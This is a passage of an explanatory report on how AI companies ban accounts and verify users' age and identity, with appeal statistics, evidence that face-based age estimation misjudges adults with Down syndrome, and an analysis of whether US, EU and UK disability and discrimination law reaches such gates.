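These reports come from the users themselves, some of whom had probably broken the rules. *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, found that the complaints came largely from people who had resold credits, shared accounts or subscribed through countries with lower prices. Others said they had done none of these things.

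A few days earlier, OpenAI had limited how many paid accounts could use one device or payment card. But a care worker who pays for several residents' subscriptions with one card could look like a reseller, and so could a large family sharing one computer. Shared payment cards could plausibly lead to disabled people being over-represented among wrongful bans, but there are no figures to test this.

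新浪网's *突然大规模封号，ChatGPT回应* (2026) repeats reports that Google also banned hundreds of paying subscribers who used OpenClaw, a third-party tool, because their "malicious use" had made the service worse for others.

The best evidence of wrongful bans comes from OpenAI, which admitted that it suspended some users by mistake on 5 June 2026. Pingoru's *OpenAI incident* (2026), which copies the company's status updates, records that OpenAI had restored their accounts by the next morning and emailed them.

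Some people whose bans dated from that day say they remained locked out. In *Account Deactivated*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, rvarella reported receiving an automated rejection after appealing. A support worker confirmed that a known issue had led to some accounts being "incorrectly deactivated" and suggested a second appeal, but rvarella couldn't submit one. Support then upheld the ban without giving a reason. rvarella may have broken a rule, but nobody outside OpenAI can check. In another thread, *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a support worker acknowledged that OpenAI might have processed a user's appeal before it rolled out the wider fix.

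OpenAI users appeal through a link in the ban email or, if they never got one, through a form or the help centre's chat. Anthropic's users must log in to the banned account to reach the appeal form. They can also download their data from the account, though Anthropic may restrict this depending on the violation. OpenAI's support sent one user, rvarella, to a separate privacy portal for data requests.

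Users may have to write an appeal without knowing what they did wrong, which is harder in a second language or with a cognitive disability. They may also get only one attempt. OpenAI told one user, in a second thread titled *Account Deactivated*, that it would not consider further appeals. Some appeals do succeed. 机器之心 mentions a security researcher whom OpenAI banned for "Cyber Abuse" and reinstated 11 days later with an apology.

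### Counting bans and reversals

Anthropic has published ban and appeal totals every six months. The figures below come from Anthropic (2025) for 2024, *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) for early 2025, and the January and July 2026 editions of the same page for the rest, except the appeal figures for late 2025, which are Anthropic's as quoted in *Public Data. Public Sources* by the campaign site No AI Lockout.

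| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | About 1,000 | About 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic reversed 0.37% of its bans. That figure leaves out any wrongful bans that users didn't appeal or that reviewers upheld.

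Only about 3.5% of bans led to an appeal. Someone who opens hundreds of fake accounts expects to lose some and probably won't appeal, so much of the silence may come from people who deserved the ban. But honest people also give up, miss the email or move to a competitor. Reviewers can make mistakes too, particularly if they see only the evidence that led to the ban. If reviewers never restore an account that deserved its ban, then

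wrongful bans = reversals ÷ (share of wrongly banned people who appeal × share of their appeals that succeed)

If 80% of wrongly banned people appeal and 90% of them win, the 42,000 reversals imply about 58,000 wrongful bans, or 0.5% of all bans. If only 20% appeal and half of them win, the reversals imply 420,000, or 3.7%. These appeal and success rates are hypothetical, and Anthropic's totals fit either pair. Both estimates would be too high if reviewers also restored some rule-breakers out of leniency.

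The jump in 2026 is hard to interpret. Bans rose almost eightfold in six months, and the share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled. Anthropic may have banned people less carefully or reviewed appeals more carefully. The totals also don't separate bans by cause, so they can't show whether people banned for their location, for example, win appeals more often than people banned for what they asked.

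The Digital Services Act, an EU law, requires online services to publish information about their moderation. OpenAI's 2024 report under the act covers accounts it closed for content-related violations, so it seems to leave out bans for sharing an account or using it from the wrong country.

### Proving one's age to Persona

An adult in ChatGPT's teen version can start an age check in the account settings, if the option is available. Persona runs the check for OpenAI and, depending on the country, asks for a live selfie, a government document or both.

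For the selfie, the person takes a photo of their face in real time with a phone or webcam. For the document, they upload a photo of a valid passport, driving licence or similar card that shows their full name, date of birth and face. They may cover the identity number. Persona checks the date of birth and compares the photo on the document with the selfie. OpenAI says someone who can't take a selfie can use a document instead.

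Persona sends OpenAI a date of birth or an estimated age, but not the selfie or the document, which it deletes within seven days of the check.

People who fail or refuse the check can usually keep using the teen version. In Italy, however, customers have 60 days to verify their age, after which OpenAI disables the account until they do. Persona may also ask them for both a selfie and a document, so a document alone may not be enough for someone who can't take a selfie.

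Anthropic uses two different checks. A company called Yoti runs one for suspected minors (Anthropic, *Age assurance on Claude*). Persona runs the other, which may appear when someone uses certain features or as part of routine checks (Anthropic, *Identity verification on Claude*).

| | ChatGPT age check | Claude age check | Claude identity check |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person provides | Selfie, document or both | Selfie, document or Yoti's app | Physical document, possibly a selfie |
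| What the AI company learns | Date of birth or estimated age | Pass or fail | Can view the records through Persona |
| When the images are deleted | Within seven days | As soon as Yoti has checked the age | Anthropic decides |
| Cost of not passing an age check | Teen version | No account | – |

Claude is for adults only, so Anthropic disables the account of anyone it suspects is a minor. A wrongly flagged adult therefore loses much more on Claude than on ChatGPT, although Yoti's check offers more ways to pass and reveals less to the company.

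### Who gets stuck at each step

People without current documents depend on the selfie, and have no other proof to offer if the software estimates that they are too young. Blind people can't hold a driving licence, the document many adults use most, and asylum seekers may have handed their passport to the authorities. Claude's identity check has no selfie-only route, and Anthropic refuses expired documents, digital licences and temporary paper ones, so a person waiting for a replacement card can't pass the check until it arrives. OpenAI also asks some users to prove their identity, separately from their age, and its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* warns that the company can't make exceptions.

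People who can't position a camera have trouble with both the document photo and the live selfie. *The Faces Age Verification Cannot Read*, a newsletter commentary, points out that a blind person can't see whether a document is lying flat in the frame. It also argues that a tremor can blur the image, which a *liveness check* (a test that a real person is in front of the camera) may treat as an attempt to cheat. The commentary gives no measurements, but both problems are plausible. A helper can photograph the document, which makes that route easier than a live selfie, but the user then has to show the helper their papers and perhaps explain what they wanted to discuss with a chatbot.

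Privacy-conscious people may be able to pass both steps but unwilling to try. Persona's seven-day limit reduces the risk of a leak, but users have to trust Persona to keep to it. Submitting a document doesn't solve this, because it shows their name as well as their face. Someone who started using a VPN so that companies couldn't identify them may reasonably prefer the teen version of ChatGPT, but a Claude user who refuses loses the account.

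### Adults whose faces look younger to software

The document route matters most for people whose faces the software misreads. In *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome*, Rondina, Vinci and colleagues (2025) tested two commercial tools, ClarifAI and Amazon's Rekognition, on 200 photos of people with Down syndrome and 200 of people without it. They knew the ages of 130 of the people with Down syndrome and concluded that both tools sometimes placed adults in this group in children's age ranges.

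The comparison group was older, which made its members less likely to pass for teenagers. Restricting the study's published counts to people aged 20 to 39 gives a fairer comparison:

| Tool | Adults with Down syndrome labelled under 20 | Other adults labelled under 20 |
|---|---|---|
| ClarifAI | 21 of 73 (29%) | 2 of 49 (4%) |
| Rekognition | 18 of 73 (25%) | 4 of 46 (9%) |

The ClarifAI gap is much too large to be chance, while the Rekognition gap is borderline. A test of overall accuracy would have missed both. ClarifAI put 48% of people with Down syndrome and 49% of the comparison group in the right age range, and Rekognition was slightly more accurate for people with Down syndrome. Most of the errors in the comparison group involved older people, such as a woman in her sixties placed in her fifties, and these errors don't affect a check for being over 18.

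The study is a reason to test the systems that AI companies use, but its results can't be used to predict their error rates. Neither tool is known to be part of Persona's or Yoti's check, and both may have changed since the study was prepared for a 2023 conference. The study used photos from the web rather than selfies taken on a phone. Some of the people labelled under 20 may have been labelled 18 or 19, which would be enough to pass.

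The newsletter predicts similar errors for adults with achondroplasia (the most common form of dwarfism), Williams syndrome, or faces altered by childhood cancer treatment, and problems for people with conditions that remove eyebrows or scar the skin. It claims that nobody has measured how face-based age estimation performs on disabled people. This overlooks the work of Rondina and colleagues, but there seems to be no comparable test for any of the other conditions it lists.

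### How the stages multiply

Gates that offer a fallback check shut out an honest user only if the classifier flags them and they then fail the check. The share of honest users shut out is therefore the flag rate multiplied by the failure rate among the people flagged. With invented numbers:

| | Wrongly flagged | Fail the fallback check | Shut out | Per 100,000 honest users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
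| Typical users | 1% | 2% | 0.02% | 20 |
| Atypical users | 5% | 20% | 1% | 1,000 |

Atypical users are five times as likely to be flagged and, once flagged, ten times as likely to fail the check that follows, so they are fifty times as likely to be shut out. A company that examined only its classifier would find the fivefold difference in flagging but not the tenfold difference in failing the check.

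Appeals can widen the gap. If they restore access for half of the typical users who were shut out but only a fifth of the atypical ones, 0.01% of typical users and 0.8% of atypical users remain shut out, and the gap grows to eightyfold. This could happen if atypical users find it harder to write a persuasive appeal or never reach the form.

The failure rate has to be measured among the people the classifier flags, because the trait that gets someone flagged can also make them fail the check. Suppose the classifier flags 5% of atypical users, and 20% of all atypical users would fail the check. If the classifier mostly flags blind screen-reader users, 60% of whom would fail, about 3% of atypical users would be locked out instead of 1%. Adults with Down syndrome could face a similar problem if an age classifier underestimated their age from their writing and the selfie check underestimated it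 from their face. Flagged VPN users may be less likely to fail than other atypical users, since many have a passport and can hold a camera steady, and the main question is whether they are willing to complete the check.

Flagged users who pass the check still have to hand over a selfie or a document. In the table, this happens to 4% of atypical users and about 1% of typical users.

A company that relies on its own records may not notice any of this, because it only learns that a flag was wrong when the person passes the check. In the invented example, the company would learn about 98% of its mistakes with typical users but only 80% with atypical ones. The other 20% of wrongly flagged atypical users would be shut out without the company learning of its mistake.

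## Does accessibility law forbid gates that misjudge disabled users?

Disability law in the United States, the EU and the UK probably forbids a gate that keeps disabled people out when the company could easily have offered them another way in. But in much of the United States, a claim against an AI company would fail before a judge examined the gate, because many federal courts apply the main disability law only to businesses with a physical location. The technical standards that most companies follow cover the puzzle a person sees but not how often an invisible score wrongly triggers one.

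### American rules on screening people out

Title III of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), the main US disability law, covers "public accommodations", which are businesses open to the public. Federal regulations (eCFR, *Specific Requirements*) bar these businesses from using eligibility criteria that screen out, or tend to screen out, disabled people. A business can defend such *screen-out criteria* by showing that they are necessary for providing its service, but not by showing that it meant no harm.

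The ADA National Network's *Can a public accommodation use eligibility criteria* gives an example that resembles an identity check. A shop that accepts only a driving licence as identification for cheque payments could be discriminating against people with impaired vision if it could have accepted another document.

The rule protects individuals as well as groups, so a claimant doesn't necessarily have to compare false-positive rates, as people bringing disparate-impact claims usually do. But the claimant must connect the mistake with their disability. A single wrongful block could be chance, so the evidence is much stronger if the gate blocks the claimant whenever they use a keyboard but never blocks a relative who uses a mouse on the same computer.

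A risk-score threshold determines who gets in, as a height limit does at a fairground, even if a company denies that the score is an eligibility criterion because no published rule requires visitors to move a mouse.

Businesses may also impose safety requirements, but these must reflect actual risks, not speculation, stereotypes or generalisations about disabled people. Justice Department guidance reproduced by the accessibility website Corada says that height limits on some amusement rides and a swimming standard for rafting trips, for example, could be justified. All classifiers generalise, but usually about users as a whole. A company that assumed screen-reader users were likely to be bots would come closer to breaking this rule than one whose model was trained on data that included no screen-reader users.

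Another rule requires a business to make reasonable changes to its policies when a disabled customer needs them, unless the changes would fundamentally alter the service. It must also provide *auxiliary aids*, such as accessible technology, unless this would cause significant difficulty or expense. It must provide these aids in time and in a way that protects the person's privacy and independence. The business can't charge disabled customers extra for any of this, so a company that offered human review of a failed check only on a paid plan would be taking a legal risk.

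A claimant has to propose a workable change. In August 2026 a federal appeals court rejected claims that the ride-hailing company Lyft discriminated against disabled passengers. According to Law360's *2nd Circ. Backs Lyft In Wheelchair Access, Disability Bias Suit*, the court found the claimants' suggestions for increasing the number of wheelchair-accessible vehicles unreasonable. Verifying users with an emailed code would cost far less than adding vehicles, though an AI company might object that bots can read email too.

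Title III also covers discrimination through contracts with other companies, so the provider of an AI assistant couldn't avoid responsibility just because Cloudflare ran its bot check or Persona ran its selfie check.

### Does the ADA cover a company with no premises?

Title III prohibits discrimination in any "place of public accommodation" and lists twelve categories of such places. Crowell & Moring's *What Is a “Place”?* (2024), a law firm's analysis, notes that only one of the law's examples, "travel services", doesn't need premises. Some judges conclude that Congress meant only physical places, while others take that example as evidence that Congress meant to include more than physical places.

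The US Supreme Court hasn't settled this question, so the answer depends on where someone sues. Regional federal appeals courts, called circuits, publish interpretations that bind the trial courts in their region.

| Circuit | Is a web-only service covered? | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| First | Probably | *Carparts* (1994), about a health plan |
| Seventh | Probably | *Doe v. Mutual of Omaha* (1999), about insurance |
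| Second | Unsettled | *Pallozzi v. Allstate* (1999) suggests yes; *Mejia v. High Brew Coffee* (2024), from a trial court, held no |
| Third | No | *Grossinger v. GoDaddy* (2026), from a trial court |
| Ninth | No | *Lloyd v. Facebook* (2024) |

Crowell & Moring also count the Sixth and Eleventh Circuits among those that require a physical place. The *Carparts* court thought it would be irrational to protect people who buy a service in an office but not those who buy it by telephone or post. That reasoning fits an AI subscription well, although neither *Carparts* nor *Doe* concerned a website.

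Netflix is a closer comparison because it also sells subscriptions to an online service. In 2012 a federal court in Massachusetts, which is in the First Circuit, allowed deaf customers to sue over missing captions on Netflix's streaming service. Netflix later agreed to caption its whole catalogue. In 2015 the Ninth Circuit rejected a similar claim because the service had no connection to a physical place.

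The Ninth Circuit matters most here because it includes California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. In *Robles v. Domino's* (2019), it allowed a blind man to sue over the pizza chain's website and app. According to Disability World's *Title III and the web*, the decision relied on the connection between the app and the restaurants and left open the case of a company with no shops. *Lloyd v. Facebook* involved such a company, and Goldman reports in *Facebook Isn’t Subject to the ADA* that the court rejected the ADA claim because Facebook "is not a place of public accommodation". This was a memorandum opinion, which carries less weight than a published one, but other judges are likely to follow its reasoning.

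Nakata (2026) explains in *Accessibility Legal Update August 2026* that the claimant in *Grossinger* sued GoDaddy, which registers domain names and hosts websites, over access to his account, billing and the deletion of his non-profit's site. He had dealt with the company only online. The judge dismissed the claim without letting him amend it, because no amendment could show that GoDaddy had a physical place. She also doubted that he had shown a disability.

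State law doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Private claimants can win only a court order under the ADA, while California's Unruh Civil Rights Act also allows damages. But an Unruh claim generally requires either an ADA violation or intentional discrimination, and a classifier's errors are rarely intentional. Troutman Pepper (2022), another law firm, describes a California appeals court's decision that the ADA didn't cover a web-only retailer, which left a screen-reader user without an Unruh claim.

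A bill in Congress, the Websites and Software Applications Accessibility Act, would extend Title III to digital services with no physical location. Sommerfield, Hill and colleagues report in *Digital Accessibility Under Title III of the ADA* that it was introduced in May 2025 with bipartisan support. They didn't expect the Justice Department to write a web standard for private businesses under the current administration, or to bring many Title III cases.

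### Public bodies and organisations with federal money

Other disability rules don't depend on a physical place, but they more often apply to the organisations that provide an assistant than to the company that makes it. Title II of the ADA covers state and local government, including public universities. Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act covers organisations that receive federal financial assistance, such as most hospitals. Selling software to the government doesn't normally bring a company under Section 504, and the *Lloyd* court confirmed that it doesn't cover private companies without federal funds.

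In 2024 the government adopted detailed web rules under both laws, based on the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), W3C's international standard. In spring 2026 it postponed the compliance dates by a year. The dates below come from the Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) and, for health funding, the American Hospital Association.

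| Who must comply | Original deadline | Current deadline |
|---|---|---|
| State and local bodies with a population of 50,000 or more | 24 April 2026 | 26 April 2027 |
| Smaller bodies and special districts | 26 April 2027 | 26 April 2028 |
| Organisations with federal health funding and 15 or more employees | 11 May 2026 | 11 May 2027 |
| Organisations with federal health funding and fewer employees | 10 May 2027 | 10 May 2028 |

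The Justice Department explained that it had overestimated public bodies' staffing and technology. The National Federation of the Blind sued over both delays in May 2026. The deadlines could change again, because the department's August agenda included a plan to consider making some requirements "less burdensome".

The Title II rule covers websites and apps that a public body provides through a contract or licence. A state university that gives its students an AI assistant can therefore be responsible for barriers in another company's product. Large customers such as universities may have more influence over an AI company than any individual user, since they can demand a working alternative before signing a contract.

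The delays affect only the technical standard. According to ILRU's *Public Entities*, Title II regulations already prohibit public bodies from using criteria that unnecessarily screen out disabled people. A disabled student who keeps getting blocked by an assistant's bot check could use that rule against the university now.

### Does European law cover an AI subscription?

The European Accessibility Act, an EU directive, has applied to services since 28 June 2025. It covers only the products and services it lists, which include e-commerce services but not AI assistants. The directive defines e-commerce services as those a business provides at a distance, through a website or app and at a consumer's request, with the aim of making a consumer contract. Selling a ChatGPT subscription to someone in France seems to fit that definition.

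The directive requires e-commerce services to make their identification, security and payment functions "perceivable, operable, understandable and robust", the four principles behind WCAG. This is the closest accessibility law comes to mentioning gates directly. A CAPTCHA at sign-up is a security function, and a selfie check is an identification function. An adult who can't operate one of these checks when trying to subscribe could argue that the company is breaking the law.

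The directive less clearly covers the chat itself once a customer has subscribed, or free accounts, where the user buys nothing. Contracts from before the start date may continue unchanged for up to five years. Service companies with fewer than ten staff and low turnover are exempt. Others can argue that compliance would be a disproportionate burden, though a large AI company would struggle to show this for one alternative check.

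National authorities may read the law broadly. The Luxembourg government's accessibility website, accessibilite.public.lu, warns that even a contact form can count as an electronic communications service, so an inaccessible CAPTCHA on one could lead to sanctions.

### Reasonable adjustments in the UK

The directive doesn't apply in Great Britain, where the Equality Act 2010 requires service providers to make reasonable adjustments. If a provider's rule or practice puts disabled people at a substantial disadvantage compared with others, it must take reasonable steps to remove that disadvantage. "Substantial" means only more than minor or trivial. The provider can't pass the cost on to disabled people, but it doesn't have to change the fundamental nature of its service.

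This duty suits gates better than Title III does. It covers free services as well as paid ones and doesn't require a physical place. It is also anticipatory, so a company has to consider disabled customers in general before any of them complains. A company that launched a bot check without testing it with a screen reader or a switch device would have trouble showing that it had considered them.

A puzzle's delay could count as a disadvantage even if the user eventually gets through. W3C cites an estimate by Cloudflare's developers that a CAPTCHA takes 32 seconds on average, and W3C expects disabled people to need longer. One slow puzzle might be trivial, but several a day probably wouldn't be. A claimant might first have to show that the Act applies to a company serving UK customers from abroad.

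### What WCAG requires, and what it misses

WCAG usually requires every image to have a text description that a screen reader can read aloud. CAPTCHAs are an exception, because a description would give bots the answer. The site must still label the image as a CAPTCHA and offer another version that uses a different sense, such as hearing. W3C stresses that the exception covers only the content of the puzzle, so buttons, error messages and keyboard controls must meet the normal rules.

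A picture puzzle with an audio version can therefore satisfy WCAG even though deafblind people can use neither.

WCAG 2.2 added a rule for logins called Accessible Authentication. A site may not make people pass a cognitive test, such as remembering a password or solving a puzzle, unless it offers an alternative or some help, such as letting a password manager fill in the field. But the minimum version of the rule allows tests that ask people to recognise objects, so "select every fire hydrant" is acceptable. The American rules for public bodies refer to WCAG 2.1, which doesn't include the login rule.

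In September 2025, accessibilite.public.lu said it expected the 2026 update of EN 301 549, the European accessibility standard, to add the login rule. As an example of the problem, it cited a security question on Luxembourg's government portal that asked users for half of ten. It interpreted the rule as banning CAPTCHAs that test cognitive functions from public websites. But the rule's wording covers only steps in an authentication process, so it may not apply to a puzzle that appears before a visitor has an account.

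None of this limits the error rate of an invisible score. WCAG tests cover what a page presents and whether people can operate it. A site could pass all of them and still use a score that rejects everyone who uses a switch device, because the auditor would be testing a page those users never reach.

One WCAG rule might close part of this gap by requiring everything on a page to work from a keyboard, without specific timings for individual keystrokes. If a classifier regularly blocks people who use only a keyboard, they could argue that the page doesn't work from a keyboard for them. That would stretch a rule written for buttons and menus, and an auditor who tabbed through the page once and got in would find no violation.

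The European directive's wording is more promising, because a security function that refuses people for using a screen reader is hardly "operable" by them. However, a company that meets an officially recognised European standard is presumed to comply with the directive. If the standard doesn't cover errors in the score, a company could be presumed compliant even though its gate misjudges disabled users.

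accessibilite.public.lu sees the problem but offers only advice. It recommends invisible checks over puzzles, and says every site manager must test them so that disabled visitors aren't "systematically blocked". Its September 2025 survey found CAPTCHAs on 101 of 821 Luxembourg public websites. At least 53 of those sites used a version of reCAPTCHA that can show picture puzzles.

### Lawsuits and enforcement so far

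Website accessibility is one of the busiest areas of US disability litigation, but very few of the lawsuits would expose a biased classifier score. Accessibility.com's *October 2026 website accessibility lawsuit report* (2026) counted 160 federal lawsuits that month. In a sample of 92, repeat plaintiffs brought 97%, and 96% included a claim that a site didn't work with screen readers. The report's headline figures don't separate CAPTCHAs from other barriers.

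A repeat plaintiff can find an unlabelled button in minutes, but they can't see their risk score and may not know why a site turned them away. Sommerfield and colleagues add that most website cases settle without a ruling on whether a check was necessary.

Courts may also dismiss claims from people who have no real interest in the service. Nakata describes a New York case from August 2026 in which a blind man sued a seller of leather goods. The judge concluded that he was a "tester" who wouldn't return, partly because the shop had never stocked the Brazilian leather he claimed to want. Someone who has lost months of saved chats could much more easily show that they wanted to return.

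*European Accessibility Act 2026* (Satish M, 2026) found court cases and warning letters in Europe by late November, but no published fines. In France, two disability associations have sued four grocery chains over websites that blind people couldn't use. *From Reactive Litigation to Proactive Compliance*, an advertisement for a September webinar by Deque, which sells accessibility software, described the case as unfinished and predicted that it would set a precedent. A ruling would help clarify what the law requires of online sales, including the steps where customers identify themselves.

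### A bot score with a puzzle behind it

Suppose a man with a spinal injury uses a switch to operate his computer. An AI assistant's bot check flags him on every visit and shows him a picture puzzle, which expires before he can select all the tiles.

He could argue that the score and the puzzle together screen out switch users, and that the company doesn't need this puzzle. W3C warns that software can largely crack image-based puzzles, so it is hard to argue that the company needs one to keep bots out. He could ask for a longer time limit or a code sent to his phone as a reasonable modification.

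The company's best defence is that it has to check visitors somehow, because every fake visitor uses expensive hardware. It could add that a puzzle saves money even if it stops only the cheapest bots, and that the score spares most disabled visitors from seeing the puzzle. Gaggi's study of reCAPTCHA v3 found no clear difference between visually impaired people and others, which would support the last point, but it involved a different vendor and didn't examine switch users.

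There is no data on how often the company's own check flags switch users or how many of those flagged then fail, which hurts whichever side has the burden of proof. Under Title III, the claimant must show that the gate tends to screen out disabled people, so he needs his own record of repeated failures. If he succeeds, the company must show that the gate is necessary, and it can't do that convincingly if it has never tried anything else.

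### Age prediction with a selfie behind it

An adult with Down syndrome whom ChatGPT places in the teen version would gain little by challenging the age limit itself. Her stronger argument would be that she has no way to prove her age, if the selfie software also takes her for a teenager and she has no passport or driving licence. She would be much like the shopper who has identification but no driving licence, and could ask for another method, such as confirmation from a bank or a review by trained staff.

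OpenAI could cite the lawsuits over teenagers harmed after using chatbots as evidence of an actual risk. It could also argue that a misjudged user can still use most of ChatGPT and can verify her age with a document instead of a selfie. These are good answers for most users, but not for someone without documents. Anthropic would find it harder to argue that users keep partial access, because a suspected minor loses the whole Claude account until the check succeeds.

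Companies should also be careful about demanding medical evidence before offering an alternative. Title III regulations bar ticket sellers from requiring proof of disability before selling wheelchair-accessible seats. That rule doesn't cover age checks, but a court might find the principle persuasive. A company could offer the alternative to anyone who asks.

Nobody outside the companies knows how often their age models flag disabled adults, or how often the selfie checks then fail them. Rondina and colleagues tested different software on people with Down syndrome, so their results would justify asking a company for its own figures but wouldn't prove that its check discriminates.

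### An automated ban

The ban most like those AI users describe happened on Facebook. The plaintiff in *Young v. Facebook, Inc.* (2011), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, was a woman with bipolar disorder who had gained about 4,300 Facebook friends through pages about cancer. In June 2010 Facebook disabled her account and told her the decision was final. She couldn't reach a human by phone or email, so she drove from Maryland to the company's headquarters in California, where a receptionist let her fill in a form.

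Two days later, she received an email explaining that security systems had flagged her because she had sent friend requests too quickly or because too many of them had been ignored. Facebook restored the account, then permanently disabled it soon after she got home. She drove back to California and sued.

She lost because the judge held that Facebook operated "only in cyberspace", didn't offer its service to the public at its headquarters, and wasn't sufficiently connected to a physical place by selling gift cards in other companies' shops. Her Unruh claim also failed because she hadn't alleged intentional discrimination, and the judge wrote that Facebook's systems treated all users "in the same cold, automated way".

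Treating every user equally coldly is a defence to a claim of intentional discrimination, but not to a request for a reasonable modification, which is by definition an exception to a rule that applies to everyone. The best claim today would therefore challenge the appeal process rather than the ban. A person with a cognitive disability could ask for a plain explanation, more time and a conversation with a human. In the UK, they could make that argument without having to show that the service is connected to a physical place.

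The company would answer that she broke its rules and that explaining its methods would teach abusers how to avoid detection. That is a reasonable objection to revealing every signal, but a weak reason to stop her from speaking to somebody. Only the company knows what triggered the ban and whether her disability explains it, and an American claimant may never find out. The judge dismissed Young's case before either side had to produce evidence, so Facebook never had to show how its security system worked or how often it was wrong.

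## Can a disparate-impact claim or data protection law reach these gates?

US federal law gives customers of an AI assistant almost no way to bring a disparate-impact claim, because the laws that allow such claims cover jobs, housing and a few other fields. The UK allows them for services in general, and EU law allows them for ethnic origin and sex. European data protection law doesn't depend on comparing groups, so it is the only one of these that helps someone who is unusual only in using a VPN. Its strongest rights apply only when the gate does the person serious harm.

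### Three steps and a hair test

*Disparate impact* occurs when a rule that is neutral on its face burdens a protected group more than others. The idea is most developed in American employment law. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department legal opinion, sets out the three steps of a claim under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which bans job discrimination:

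1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with a smaller impact, called a *less discriminatory alternative*.

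The worker doesn't have to prove that the employer meant to discriminate.

*Jones v. City of Boston* applied these steps to a test that nearly everyone passed. Between 1999 and 2006, Boston's police department tested hair for traces of drugs. According to Quimbee's summary of *Jones v. City of Boston*, more than 99% of white people and more than 98% of black people tested negative. The test could confuse drug use with mere exposure to drugs. According to Justia's *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), the claimants were all black and included officers the department had fired after they tested positive for cocaine and an applicant who had lost a job offer.

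The First Circuit appeals court decided in 2014 that the gap counted as a disparate impact. In 2016 it agreed that the test was job related but found that the officers might still win on the third step, and it sent the case back without deciding who should win. Courthouse News reports that the department could have given random urine tests to the few officers who failed the hair test, which might have been just as accurate.

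Most AI companies could justify their gates, the second step of a disparate-impact case, by pointing to fake accounts that use up expensive computing or to lawsuits over harm to teenagers. The claimant would then need to propose a less discriminatory alternative. Gates often already include a second check like the one the Boston officers wanted, so the claimant would have to show that the flagged group can't pass that check and propose one that the group can pass.

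The first step also requires the claimant to identify the practice that causes the gap, which is difficult when a company combines dozens of secret signals into one score. Title VII lets a court treat the whole process as a single practice if the claimant can show that its parts can't be separated. But the Office of Legal Counsel wants claimants to show a specific cause at the start of a lawsuit, when they usually can't yet demand the company's data.

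### Whose burden counts

These laws protect specific traits, which differ from law to law. The table shows the main legal routes open to a customer whom an AI company's gate misjudges.

| Who is misjudged | US federal law | EU law | UK law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-native speakers | Mostly intentional discrimination only | Only if the burden follows ethnic origin | Indirect discrimination by nationality or ethnic origin |
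| Disabled people | Disability law, where it covers the company | Accessibility rules and national law | Indirect discrimination and reasonable adjustments |
| Adults mistaken for minors | None | National law | Indirect discrimination by age |
| People who use privacy tools | None | None | None |

Disabled people usually have a better claim under the disability-specific duties, which can help an individual without statistics about a group.

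Language isn't normally a protected trait, so non-native speakers have to use it as a stand-in for national or ethnic origin. Rotterdam accepted that link when it concluded that the language fields in its welfare model stood in for migrant background. However, comparing people by origin instead of language makes the gap look smaller. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 5% of non-native speakers and 1% of native speakers, and that 60% of foreign nationals and 5% of citizens are non-native speakers. It would wrongly flag 3.4% of foreign nationals and 1.2% of citizens, so a fivefold gap by language becomes about a threefold gap by nationality.

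Discrimination law does not protect VPN users as such, because using a VPN is a choice. A ban on VPNs might still burden people of one national origin more, such as emigrants who use a VPN to reach websites back home. A claimant would need figures on VPN use by national origin, and the gap between groups would probably shrink in the same way.

### How large a gap is large enough?

American agencies have judged job tests by the *four-fifths rule* since 1978. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), they generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four fifths of the highest group's rate, but not if it is above.

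In the earlier threshold example, the gate wrongly flagged 1% of typical users and 9.2% of the most burdened group. Their pass rates are therefore 99% and about 91%, a ratio of 0.92. The gate meets the four-fifths rule even though it flags the group nine times as often. The other two thresholds give even stranger results:

| Typical users wrongly flagged | Atypical users wrongly flagged | Ratio of pass rates | How many times as often flagged | Meets the four-fifths rule? |
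|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26.0% | 0.78 | 5 | No |
| 1% | 9.2% | 0.92 | 9 | Yes |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.98 | 18 | Yes |

Only the gate with the smallest ratio between the groups' flag rates breaks the four-fifths rule. If a gate wrongly flags 1% of typical users, it can flag about 20% of another group and still meet the rule. The rule works better for a hiring test that half the applicants fail than for a gate that almost everyone passes.

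The strictest gate flags fewer than two extra people in every hundred, while the loosest flags 21, so a court could reasonably worry more about the loosest.

The result also depends on whether passing is counted per visit or per month. Suppose people visit 20 times a month and errors are independent across visits. At the middle threshold, about 82% of typical users would go the month without a wrongful flag, compared with 14% of the atypical group. The ratio is 0.17, so a gate that meets the four-fifths rule per visit falls far short of it per month. A claimant whose complaint is constant interruption should count months. A company that only asks people to tick a box would prefer to count visits, and could argue that someone who ticks it has passed.

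The regulation allows smaller differences to count if they are significant "in both statistical and practical terms". In *Jones*, the First Circuit required only statistical significance. The court explained that small impacts usually need large samples to be statistically significant, so few of them would lead to lawsuits (quoted in Maatman and Riley, 2014). *The First Circuit Strikes Out in Jones v. City of Boston* (Stenger, 2015) argues for a practical-significance requirement.

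The Reddit study shows how much this choice matters. The detector flagged 1.9% of posts from autism forums and 1.5% of the others. After adjusting for the posts' length and other features, Chambers and Kelley found that the odds of a flag were about 25% higher in the autism forums, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce (p = 0.001). If this had been a hiring test and autism a trait covered by Title VII, the gap could have satisfied the first step of a disparate-impact claim in the First Circuit, but the ratio of pass rates, 0.996, is far above the four-fifths threshold.

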